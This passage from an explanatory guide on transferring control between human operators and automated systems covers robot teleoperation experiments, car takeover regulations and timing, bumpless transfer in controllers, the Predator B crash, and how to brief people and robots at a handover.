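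| Operator and software can both switch | 350 s | 15.1, of which the software started 3.4 |

Only the difference between the first two times was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the software slowed people down. But the software and the operators did conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or spent a while squeezing past a box that was not on the map. The software detected a lack of progress and took over, and the operators took control back because they hadn't finished. Consistent with this, operators themselves switched about 11.7 times per run when the software could also switch, compared with 9.1 when it couldn't. Many said they generally trusted the software but felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive.

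Runs in which the software switched more often tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.68. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the conflicts may have wasted time, or that the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly. The study had 12 participants, too few to tell these explanations apart.

The software could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but this pause did not prevent the conflicts. It gave neither side any new information. The software was still working towards the centre of the office while the operator was heading for the sign, and neither had a way to signal that their goals differed.

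This is why Chiou and colleagues propose that the operator and the software negotiate over control. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand it over, and the software could insist in a critical situation. The software would also give its reason for switching. A message such as "no progress towards the office centre" would show the operator at once that the software had the wrong goal. They also want software that can work out what the operator is trying to do. A simpler remedy might be a button that tells the software to leave the operator alone for 30 seconds. They tested none of these ideas, so the experiment supports their account of the problem better than their proposed solutions.

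### Is a confirmation worth the delay?

Three short sentences take perhaps four seconds to say. In that time, a car at 130 km/h travels 144 metres, a destroyer at 20 knots about 41 metres, and Chiou and colleagues' robot at most 1.6 metres. Four seconds of discussion could be fatal in the car if the danger is close, but will usually do very little harm with the robot.

The thrust transfer on the *McCain* was not urgent. The captain ordered it to make the helmsman's job easier, and an acknowledgement would have added only a few seconds, whereas the confusion between the helmsman's call and the collision lasted 3 minutes and 19 seconds. The acknowledgement might not have prevented the accident, because a sailor can press a button without reading what it accepts, and the mismatched propellers would still have turned the ship. But it would have given two people a chance to notice that the wrong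 function was being transferred.

Confirmations also take attention. In the second experiment, the software started 3.4 changes per run, so confirmations lasting four seconds each would take about 14 seconds. Runs with software switching took 22 seconds longer than runs without it. Even if conflicts caused that entire gap, confirmations could use up more than half of the time they saved, unless operators kept driving while they answered.

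Requiring an answer every time would also stop the software from taking over when the operator is too busy to respond, which is one of its purposes. A sensible compromise is to interpret silence according to what the operator is doing. If the joystick has been idle and the robot is standing still, the software could announce its intention, wait a few seconds and take over unless the operator objects. If the operator is actively driving, it should wait for a yes. In an emergency, it should brake without waiting, then immediately tell the operator what it did and who has control now.

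### What the rules require a system to show and record

The main international rule on these transfers in cars is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car while active, and the driver must be able to take over. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force on 22 January 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a major revision that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and introduced specifications for data collection. Countries adopted a further amendment in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

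According to the regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, the driver can override the system at any time. When the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, it must immediately suspend any built-in screen that the driver is using for something other than driving. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car, so the regulation does not leave an unresponsive driver in charge of a moving car.

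Vehicles carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which is meant to show afterwards whether the driver or the system was in control. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the vehicle keeps it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change under which Regulation 157 would not apply to a lane keeping system already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems. Anyone judging a car's handover therefore has to check which regulation the manufacturer used for approval and which amendments were in force at the time.

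Regulation 157 does not cover a tracked robot in a pump room, so the robot's designer has to decide what to record. Miller and colleagues report that digital logs helped the *McCain* investigators rule out a malfunction, but that three sailors denied touching anything that could have moved the steering, and the Navy never established exactly how it was moved. A more useful log would record, for every change of control, the time, the function, the old and new holders, who or what started the change and from which control, whether the other side accepted, and the reason given.

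## Matching the controls at the moment of transfer

Even when an operator and a robot agree on who has control, the handover can cause damage if the new controller's first command differs sharply from the old controller's last one. To prevent this, the new controller needs to receive that last command and adjust anything it stored earlier to match.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A car's cruise control, for example, subtracts the measured speed from the speed the driver has set and uses the difference, called the error, to calculate how far to open the throttle. The throttle setting is the controller's output.

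The simplest rule makes the output proportional to the error. Zero error then gives zero output, so a car climbing a hill settles slightly below the target speed, where the remaining error keeps the throttle open. A higher gain, meaning more output per unit of error, reduces the remaining error but doesn't remove it. In a simulation in the textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), raising the gain from 1 to 5 cut the lasting error from 50% of the requested change to 17%, but a gain of 8 made the process unstable.

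The usual fix is to add a second term, the integral, which sums the error over time. While the car is too slow, the integral grows and opens the throttle further, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. A controller with both terms is called a proportional-integral, or PI, controller. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 power-plant units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers were PI controllers.

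The integral causes trouble when the controller can't affect the error. In another of the textbook's simulations, a car meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully, yet the integral keeps growing for 20 seconds. The car then overshoots its target speed and doesn't settle until 35 seconds after reaching the hill. The same build-up can occur while a person is working the throttle, if the software keeps summing an error it can't correct.

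### Bumpless transfer

Engineers call a switch without a jump in output a bumpless transfer. For a PI controller, the condition for one takes two lines of algebra. The controller's output is

u = K·e + I

where K is the gain, e is the present error and I is the present value of the integral term. At the switch, u has to equal the output the person was applying, u(manual). The design fixes K, and the process fixes e at that moment, so only I can change:

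I = u(manual) − K·e

If K = 2, e = 3 and the manual output is 10, then I must be 10 − (2 × 3) = 4. The table compares this value with two other starting values.

| Value of I at the switch | First automatic output | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 12, left over from before the person took over | 18 | Up by 8 |
| 0, after wiping the memory | 6 | Down by 4 |
| 4, from the formula | 10 | None |

Wiping the controller's memory therefore causes a jump too. The controller already has K and e, so it needs only the manual output from outside.

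Åström and Murray describe a controller that prepares for the switch continuously. While a person is in control, an extra feedback path pushes the integral towards the value that would reproduce the person's output. The error pulls the integral slightly away from that value. If the tracking gain is ten times the integral gain, the error stays at 3 and the person's output is 10, the controller's output settles at 10.3. This offset is usually acceptable because the controller is nearly ready whenever the person lets go.

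After a smooth start, the output can still move away from where the person left it. In the example, the error is still 3, so the integral grows from 4 and the output climbs from 10. In a question published on ISA Interchange, a blog of the International Society of Automation, Brian Hrankowsky writes that 99% of people in his plants use "bumpless transfer" in a stricter sense, where the target also changes to match the measured value at the switch. The error is then zero, so the output doesn't move until the target or the measurement changes.

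The stricter version has its own risk. If an operator has turned a heater down for maintenance, the controller will hold the low temperature indefinitely. Whoever returns control has to say whether the old target still applies and what else about the task has changed.

When software hands control to a person, the person's lever has to start at the position that matches the software's last output. Software can't move an ordinary lever the way it can overwrite a stored number, so the lever stays where somebody left it.

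### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B flown by US Customs and Border Protection along the Mexican border lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) traces the power loss to one lever.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally, a pilot flew the aircraft from one and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Both consoles had a "condition lever", but the lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

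| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Propeller blades turned edge-on to the airflow | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

Soon after 3 a.m. the pilot's console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required him to match the camera console's controls to those of the console in command, and to have a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. He told investigators that he was in a hurry. He didn't use the checklist, and there was no second pilot.

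Control moved to the camera console at 03:32:57. One second later the data log showed the lever in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on the pilot's display. The audible alarm used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite link.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The crew shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine of climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a preset route, but it couldn't climb without engine power. The aircraft also shut down its backup satellite system to save its battery, and its automatic ignition couldn't work without that system. An instructor who came in after the transmitter was shut down looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft had sunk out of radio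 contact. It came down within 100 yards of a house and injured nobody on the ground, according to the synopsis from the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor whom Customs and Border Protection had required to be present. It listed the repeated console freezes, 16 of which were in the station's log, as one contributing factor. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. His training form showed that he had not done the modules on handover procedures.

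The checklist line for this lever could have been clearer. It ends "Match Receiving PSO" (the PSO is the pilot or sensor operator), which a hurried reader could take to mean matching the old console to the new one.

The NTSB recommended modifying the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. For example, the aircraft could keep using its last fuel command until the pilot has moved the new lever to the matching position. This would work even if the console had frozen, because the aircraft would still have the command.

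### Controls that move to match

Many robot arms now have controls that automatically match the robot's pose. The operator moves a leader arm, a small copy of the robot's arm, and the robot follows its movements. While software drives the robot, motors keep the leader arm in the robot's current pose. *HACTS* (2025), which describes one such system, warns that without this feedback a takeover can cause sudden, unintended movements.

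*CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025) instead has the robot move slowly into the leader's pose before following it, once the operator has held the leader's grippers for three seconds. This needs free space around the robot. In the pump room, a robot that did this with its arm still clamped to valve 3 could wrench the valve.

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built leader arms with touch sensors in the grips, so an operator takes over by taking hold. On one robot, commands shift gradually from the software's to the operator's over two seconds. This softens any remaining mismatch but could be too slow for an operator who grabs the controls to prevent a collision. On the other robot, when the operator lets go of the leader arm, the software sets the arm's target to its measured pose before turning position tracking back on, which is the PI reset applied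 to a physical arm.

### Outdated plans and memories in learned policies

A PI controller has one stored number to correct, but a learned policy may have far more. A learned policy is software trained on examples to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. Many policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before processing another image, and some also store recent images. If a person takes over, moves the arm and lets go, the queued actions may start from a pose the arm has left, and the stored images may show objects that are no longer there.

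*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a test suite for robot policies, counts the queued actions a robot executes after its surroundings change, and calls this number "stale-action exposure". At 30 actions per second, a queue of 20 lasts two-thirds of a second.

The obvious remedy is to empty the queue of pending plans. Ai and colleagues do this on the robot that resets its leader arm, both when the person takes over and when the person lets go, and the robot holds still until a new plan arrives. Across their eight tasks, the robots eventually succeeded at least 90% of the time after repeated retraining on people's corrections, but the team didn't measure what the resets contributed.

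Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, tested the timing of a switch between two learned controllers, rather than between a person and a robot. Their system normally discards any queued actions and switches at once. When they made it finish the queued actions first, successes in simulation fell from 119 of 130 attempts to 112. The difference is small, and some of it may come from leaving the wrong controller in charge for longer.

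Stored images need different treatment. *Stage by Stage* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between a learned policy and ordinary program code within one task. While the code moves the arm, the system can add the new images to the policy's history, and it drops any leftover plan that the movement has made invalid. When the policy was instead given a blank history at every call, which is similar to setting I to zero in the PI controller, successes on unfamiliar simulated kitchen tasks fell from 43 of 80 to 28. But the blank-history version also received a newly worded instruction at each call, so the missing history may not account for the whole drop.

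*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) provides the best evidence against always emptying the queue. It tested ten policies on simulated tasks that changed either as an instruction began or while the arm was already moving. If old plans did serious harm, changes made mid-motion should have been worse than those made at the start.

The timing of physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, made no detectable difference. The estimate was 0.6 percentage points worse mid-motion, with a margin of error that included zero. Old plans could still be harmful, because the progress a robot has made by mid-motion could offset the harm.

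Changes to the camera picture, such as noise, did 5.4 points less harm mid-motion. One policy, X-VLA, carries out a queue of 20 actions before it processes another image, and about three-quarters of its mid-motion advantage came from this queue. It had planned those actions from a clean picture, and emptying the queue forced it to plan again from a corrupted one. Only a revised instruction did more harm mid-motion, by 9.4 points in a smaller exploratory set.

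A reasonable rule is to empty the queue when somebody has moved the robot or its surroundings or changed the goal, and to consider keeping it when only the image has got worse. Emptying the queue after a real takeover rarely loses much, since the queue covered less than a second and a person may have moved the arm for a minute.

Few direct measurements exist, however. None of these experiments compared a policy that resumed its old plan with one that started afresh after a person had taken over the robot and returned control. The case for resetting after a person intervenes rests mainly on the logic of bumpless transfer and on these indirect results.

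### Momentum

A robot keeps its speed when control changes hands, even if software deletes the old plan instantly. In *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a jumping policy failed outright when it took control of a humanoid robot that was still walking, because the robot could not get into the crouch that the jump starts from. Stopping first worked, but the robot lost the momentum that would have helped the jump. In the same paper, a wheeled robot rolled over when a policy for tight, slow turns took control at cruising speed.

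Policies succeed much more often when they are trained for the switch. *RPG* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid making four different switches out of a jump, with 20 attempts at each. Ordinary policies succeeded in 5% to 25% of attempts, and policies trained for such transitions succeeded in 70% to 85%.

Delaying the transfer can also be enough to keep a robot stable. The two-legged robot in *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (2025) could tip over if its standing policy took control with both feet planted close together. Its controller now waits until one foot is at the top of its step, so that the standing policy can place that foot where it will stop the fall.

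Policies can also receive the last output directly. The policies in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) take the two previous actions as input, and their training encourages smooth movement, so the commands stay continuous when one policy replaces another.

These were all switches between policies, but the same problem arises when a person lets go of the joystick while the robot is moving and the next controller takes over.

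### A check before the transfer

This check comes before the operator and the robot confirm which of them has control. Software can do most of it in a fraction of a second, so an emergency is seldom a reason to skip it.

1. Read the command now in force for each function that is changing hands. Take it from the machine itself, since the old console may have frozen.
2. Make the receiving controller's first command equal to it, by resetting the stored values or moving the levers. If they can't match, block the transfer or keep the last command in force until they do.
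3. Decide whether the old target still applies.
4. If anyone has moved the robot or its surroundings, delete the queued actions and add recent observations to the policy's memory.
5. Compare the robot's speed, posture and grip with what the receiving controller can handle. If they don't fit, slow down or wait for a better moment.
6. Keep somebody ready to switch back, and watch the machine closely for the first few seconds. On the Predator, the engine warning appeared four seconds after the switch.

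## Briefing a person who takes over from a robot

An operator may have every lever in the right position and still not know why the robot stopped. Finding out takes time, as does reading or watching a briefing. A short briefing lets the operator act sooner, but a full one makes them less likely to act on a wrong idea of what happened. Which is better depends mainly on how long the robot can safely wait and how much damage a wrong first move could do.

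In the pump room, a short briefing might be "Tracks slipping at valve 3, arm still clamped to it." A full one would add the other items listed earlier, including the two failed attempts to reverse, and perhaps a video of the slip. An operator who gets only the short briefing can start within seconds but may repeat something the robot has already tried.

### Replaying what just happened

A robot can save its recent video and play it to whoever takes over. Sellner, Heger and colleagues tried this in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* with three robots that built a square frame out of beams and connectors. A crane held each connector still, a robot with an arm pushed a beam into it, and a third robot carried the cameras that the whole team relied on. Without help, the team took an average of 7.3 minutes to build a side of the square and succeeded 75%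 of the time. When the robots got stuck, they could call a remote person, who might be busy with something else.

Sellner and colleagues tested what the replay should contain by showing 32 people recordings of attempts to fit a beam into a connector. Each person had to name the error that had made the robot ask for help. Beforehand, they read an overview of the task and saw one example of each of the seven possible errors. Between trials, they played a video game to simulate a remote operator's other work.

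There were four displays:

- video from the camera robot
- the same video with a simplified drawing of where the beam and connector were
- the same video with two more, one looking down from the crane and one from outside the work area
- all three videos and the drawing

The replay was either a still picture or lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. Each person tried four of the combinations six times each, for a total of 768 trials.

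People answered faster after replays of 5 or 10 seconds than after the still picture or the 20-second replay. Accuracy was highest with 20 seconds, though not significantly higher than with 10. The two extra videos made people slower but more accurate. The drawing did not noticeably slow them down, perhaps because a simple diagram is easier to take in than another camera angle.

The clock started with the replay, and nobody could answer until the replay had finished. Someone who recognised the error three seconds into a 20-second replay still had to wait another 17, so the timing rule made long replays look slow. The same rule strengthens the case for short replays. People who saw a still picture could answer at once, yet on average they took longer than people who first had to watch 5 or 10 seconds of video. The short replays must have reduced thinking time by more than their own length.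 On a real display, operators should be able to stop the replay as soon as they understand the problem.

Sellner and colleagues published the experiment twice in 2006, and the two versions differ on what worked best. The conference paper was *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006).

| Version | Fastest answers | Most accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
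| Conference paper, March | 5–10 seconds of one raw video | 10 seconds of three videos |
| Journal article, July | 5–10 seconds of one video with the drawing | 20 seconds; three videos |

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. The journal article reports no significant difference in speed between one video with the drawing and one without it, and its discussion recommends both. It also reports the most accurate video length and the most accurate display separately, whereas the conference paper names a single best combination. Both versions support showing 5 to 10 seconds of video from one camera when speed matters, and using more cameras when accuracy matters. Neither gives much reason to prefer 20 seconds to 10.

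### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Sellner and colleagues measured only how long people took to name the error. They point out that a wrong diagnosis can lead to wasted recovery work, which would make accuracy more valuable than their timings suggest. A designer can include this cost with a simple sum:

expected time = watching + deciding + (chance of a wrong diagnosis × time a wrong diagnosis costs)

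Here is the sum for three possible replays, with invented numbers.

| Replay | Watching | Deciding | Chance of a wrong diagnosis | Expected time if a mistake costs 30 s | Expected time if a mistake costs 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still picture | 0 s | 25 s | 40% | 37 s | 73 s |
| 10 seconds | 10 s | 10 s | 25% | 27.5 s | 50 s |
| 20 seconds | 20 s | 8 s | 15% | 32.5 s | 46 s |

The 10-second replay is best when a mistake wastes little time, and the 20-second replay is best once a mistake wastes more than 80 seconds. In the pump room, a wrong diagnosis could bend a valve stem, which might take hours to repair, so a longer briefing would easily be worth the extra time.

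All the participants were new to the task. Sellner and colleagues suspect that experts would get what they need from a replay sooner, so a designer should measure these times again with trained operators.

### Replay or a list of changes

Replay did much worse in an experiment on people returning to a task after an interruption. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people watch about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and report important changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles or suddenly losing height. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Each person had one of five tools for catching up.

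| Tool | What it showed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | The present situation | 23 seconds to report each change from an interruption; many misses |
| Replay | Everything since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | 32 seconds for each such change; people missed half of them |
| Replay with markers | The same, with a mark on each aircraft as it changed | Fewer misses than plain replay |
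| Markers on the map | A mark on each changed aircraft until the person reported it | Few misses, but the most errors |
| List of changes | The time, aircraft and type of each change | 10 seconds for each such change; no misses and the fewest errors |

People with markers on the map knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. The list showed both, and selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map, so nobody had to search for it.

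People liked the replay regardless. They used the plain version more than 30 times per session, although there were only five interruptions, and just as often in the last session as in the first. Operators' enthusiasm for a replay therefore isn't reliable evidence that it helps them.

Sellner and colleagues' participants watched one beam at normal speed, and its movement could show why it had jammed. But St. John and colleagues' participants had to notice a few changes among 50 aircraft moving at 20 times normal speed. A replay seems suited to showing how something went wrong, and a list to showing what has changed since the operator last looked. This is a reasonable guess that still needs testing, because neither experiment compared a list with a normal-speed video.

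Most people taking over a stuck robot have both questions. In the pump room, the robot could send a list like this one, with a link to the video at the entry for the slip:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Closed valve 1 |
| 14:03 | Measured water depth: 30 cm |
| 14:06 | Closed valve 2 |
| 14:11 | Gripped valve 3 and started turning it |
| 14:12 | Tracks lost their grip (10-second video) |
| 14:13 | Tried twice to reverse, without moving; asked for help |

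The video should show the slip, which may not be in the most recent footage. If the operator joins at 14:20, the last ten seconds will show a robot standing still.

A list can contain only what the software detected. In the aircraft experiment, the software detected every important change because the researchers had defined those changes in advance. A real robot may be stuck because of something it never detected, such as a hose wrapped around one track. The hose would be missing from the list, but the operator might see it in the video.

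### What a takeover request can tell a driver

A driver in a moving car has no time to read a table of events or watch a ten-second replay, so the takeover request has to serve as the briefing. It can tell the driver to act, explain why the automation is handing over control, or describe what is ahead.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used a request that contained only an instruction to act. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times from a car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The drivers, who had been doing a memory task, had to change lanes and drive past.

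None of the drivers crashed, so a bare instruction can be enough. But every takeover called for the same manoeuvre, so after the first few the drivers would have learned nothing new from an explanation. On a real road, a driver may not know whether to brake, steer or keep going.

How the car delivers an instruction also affects how quickly the driver responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, tabulates results from Yoon and colleagues (2019). Drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds on average to respond to a visual request and 1.97 seconds when it came with a sound, although the sound gave them no more information. Adding vibration as well made almost no further difference, at 1.95 seconds.

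There is less evidence on the value of explaining why the robot is requesting a handover. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simulator experiment with four versions of a request: a beep alone, a beep after an earlier request, a beep followed by an explanation, and all of these together. This would separate the benefit of an explanation from that of more warning, but the paper contains no results.

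In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a mobile robot searching a mock disaster site for victims. The robot followed a planned route unless the operator took over, and the operator had to keep solving puzzles during the search. In one of two five-minute trials, the display also showed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser sensor. Each score gave the operator a possible reason to take over.

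Ruan and colleagues analysed results from 14 people. The scores significantly shortened the time to change control mode and reduced the reported workload, but they did not significantly change the number of victims found or how often the robot reached the end of its route. A sound alerted operators whenever a score rose, so the sound may have caused some or all of the faster response. Ruan and colleagues also compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons. This makes chance results more likely, and the response-time result (p = 0.040) is especially uncertain.

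Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Dominates* that the type of hazard strongly affected takeovers, and that it affected driving more than a second task did. In their driving simulator, people took over because of either a pedestrian or a crash, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Takeovers for the pedestrian took longer and varied more than those for the crash.

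Naming the hazard would therefore plausibly help. "Pedestrian ahead" prepares a driver for something that may move, and adds only a second or so of speech. But Azimi and colleagues did not compare requests with and without a named hazard, so they did not measure this benefit.

More information may also speed up a driver's response without improving the driving that follows. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds what the situation demands. Drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover, so a clumsy lane change could have lowered the ratings, rather than low awareness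 or capacity causing the clumsy lane change. Still, the result suggests that slowing the car down may help a struggling driver more than a longer message would.

### How much time a driver needs

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It leaves out the rest of the manoeuvre. In the review, Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

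time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

A driver who has seven seconds and first steers after two has a buffer of five seconds to finish changing lanes.

Takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly fast, but a few take much longer, so allowing only as much time as the average driver needs could leave the slowest drivers with no time to steer or brake.

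The review concludes that takeover quality rises and then falls as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers brake and steer too hard or can't avoid a collision. Past the peak, Liang and colleagues expect a gradual decline, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or let their attention drift.

The evidence is better for the rising side of this curve than for the decline. The review lists 11 studies that recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one, so they could not have found the point at which extra time starts to do harm. One exception, Wan and Wu (2018), tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. The review also cites a study in which elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

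The best time budget also depends on speed and surroundings. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that seven seconds suits a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but is too long at 80 km/h. In the Delft simulator study, where every driver had seven seconds, heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and smaller safety margins, and drivers felt less safe and less satisfied. Liang and colleagues also report that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds.

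The simulator study concluded that a buffer of about five to six seconds is best for safety and comfort, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Every driver had a budget of seven seconds, so the drivers with that buffer were those who responded within one to two seconds. They may have done better because they were more skilled or faced an easier situation. The experiment would have had to give comparable drivers different budgets to show whether the extra time itself helped.

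The drivers' own preferences are more informative. After each takeover, they said how much more or less time they would have liked. The answers fitted a line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

By this formula, a driver who takes two seconds to respond would prefer a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five would prefer about 10.4. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The resulting budgets missed the drivers' preferences by 13% less on average than a fixed seven seconds did, but no one in the experiment drove with them.

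Under the proposed rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds in all, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, would get only 8.40. Using the fitted line instead would avoid this drop. Either way, the car has to detect the problem early enough. At 100 km/h, giving the driver 9.35 seconds means issuing the request about 260 metres before the obstacle.

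In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) also recommend adapting the takeover request to the situation. They ran two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 people, one comparing time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and the other comparing a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the steering wheel. They suggest longer budgets and a warning in the line of sight for takeovers without a hazard in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and the tablet for hazards in simple surroundings. Designers should be cautious about shortening a warning before a hazard, since a driver who needs more time could crash, while one warned too early might only be annoyed.

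### Remote operators who join a stopped vehicle

Remote operators of stopped vehicles usually have more time than drivers but less context. A driver who looks up from a phone has at least felt the car slow down and can see the road.

Wolf and Diermeyer's experts described the usual order of events for remote driving. The vehicle sends a notification, and the operator connects and assesses the situation before giving any commands. Once past the problem, the operator returns the vehicle to a safe state and requests self-driving. One expert stressed that the vehicle must notify the operator when self-driving is available again. Otherwise the operator may keep driving longer than necessary or try to return control too soon.

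The briefing belongs in the assessment step, and the display should make it hard to skip. An operator who can steer as soon as the picture appears may start before understanding why the vehicle stopped. A designer could keep the driving controls locked until the operator has opened the list of changes, with an override for emergencies. The operator could still open the list without understanding it.

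Remote operators also switch between vehicles. Colley and colleagues tested displays on 23 people who handled up to four requests at once. Sellner and colleagues note that someone who looks after several robots has probably helped others since last seeing a particular one, and so remembers less about it. A briefing should therefore begin with the vehicle's identity and location, and shouldn't rely on anything the operator learned on an earlier call.

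Several robots may need the same person at the same time. Sellner and colleagues' software decided whether to request help by comparing how long the robot and the person would each probably take to do the task, including the chance that either would fail and have to retry. It didn't count the requests already waiting for that person, so robots could stand idle in a queue.

The suggested fix is to count the time the robot spends waiting for the operator. Suppose a robot estimates that it needs six minutes to solve a problem alone, while an operator needs one minute to get oriented and three to solve it. Asking for help saves two minutes if the operator is free. But if the operator will be busy for another four minutes, the robot should keep trying, provided that another attempt is safe. A better briefing shortens the time the operator needs to get oriented, which makes asking for help worthwhile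 in more cases.

Information goes out of date during a long wait. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied a version of this problem with 33 people who watched simulated videos of a ground vehicle and a drone flying ahead of it. The scene the drone filmed could change before the vehicle arrived, and in half of the cases the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors. When it did, people were more likely to take over, but did not take significantly longer to decide.

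Andersson and Othman recommend a recap of the drone's footage and a display of the time difference between the two views. They based these ideas on the experiment and earlier research but did not test whether they help. The time display is easy enough to add that it is worth adopting anyway. If the pump-room operator joins seven minutes after the request, every reading and picture in the briefing should show its age, and the robot should measure the water depth again while it waits.

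A stopped vehicle may still need help quickly, for example because it is blocking a lane or has a frightened passenger. The notification should therefore state how long the vehicle can stay where it is, so the operator knows whether there is time to watch a video or look through every camera.

### Matching the briefing to the time available

The table gives a starting point for each case, using the examples above.

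| Time available | What to give the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | An instruction through two channels, and the hazard in a word or two | A beep, a flashing sign and a voice: "Crash ahead. Take over." |
| About a minute | The greatest danger, a short list of changes, and 5–10 seconds of video that the person can skip | "Do not reverse: arm clamped to valve 3", then the events since 14:11 and the video of the slip |
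| As long as necessary, after a safe stop | The full list of items with the age of each, more cameras and a longer recording | The whole event list, the remaining valves, a fresh depth reading and a slow look round the room |

A spoken warning such as "Crash ahead. Take over." lasts about two seconds, and the driver can look at the road while hearing it. Reading takes the driver's eyes off the road, so written information should wait until the car is under control. The reason the automation disengaged can usually wait too, unless it changes what the driver should do. For example, the spoken warning should include "brakes weak" but probably not "map data missing".

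An operator with a minute might spend 5 seconds on the warning, 15 on the list and 10 on the video, which leaves 30 to look at the live picture and decide. The order matters because there may be less time than expected. If the water starts rising after 20 seconds, the operator already knows about the clamped arm and has missed only the video.

A robot that can stop safely should normally do so before it requests help. After a safe stop, the extra time a longer briefing takes matters little compared with a wrong diagnosis, though the operator will still find the important facts faster if they come first. If a car can't stop safely, slowing down early gives the driver more time than cutting a few words from the message.

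## Briefing a robot that takes control back

When an operator returns control, the robot's task list and map still describe the job as it stood when the operator took over, and the robot will act on them until something updates them. Resetting its controllers and clearing its queued actions gets it moving smoothly but doesn't update either one.

### What the robot can't find out for itself

The table lists five things a person may do while in control, using the pump room and some further invented details.

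| What the operator did | Example | What may happen if the robot isn't told |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | Closed valve 4 as well as valve 3 | The robot goes to close valve 4 again |
| Undid work | Reopened valve 2 to drain a pipe | The robot treats valve 2 as closed, or sees that it is open and closes it |
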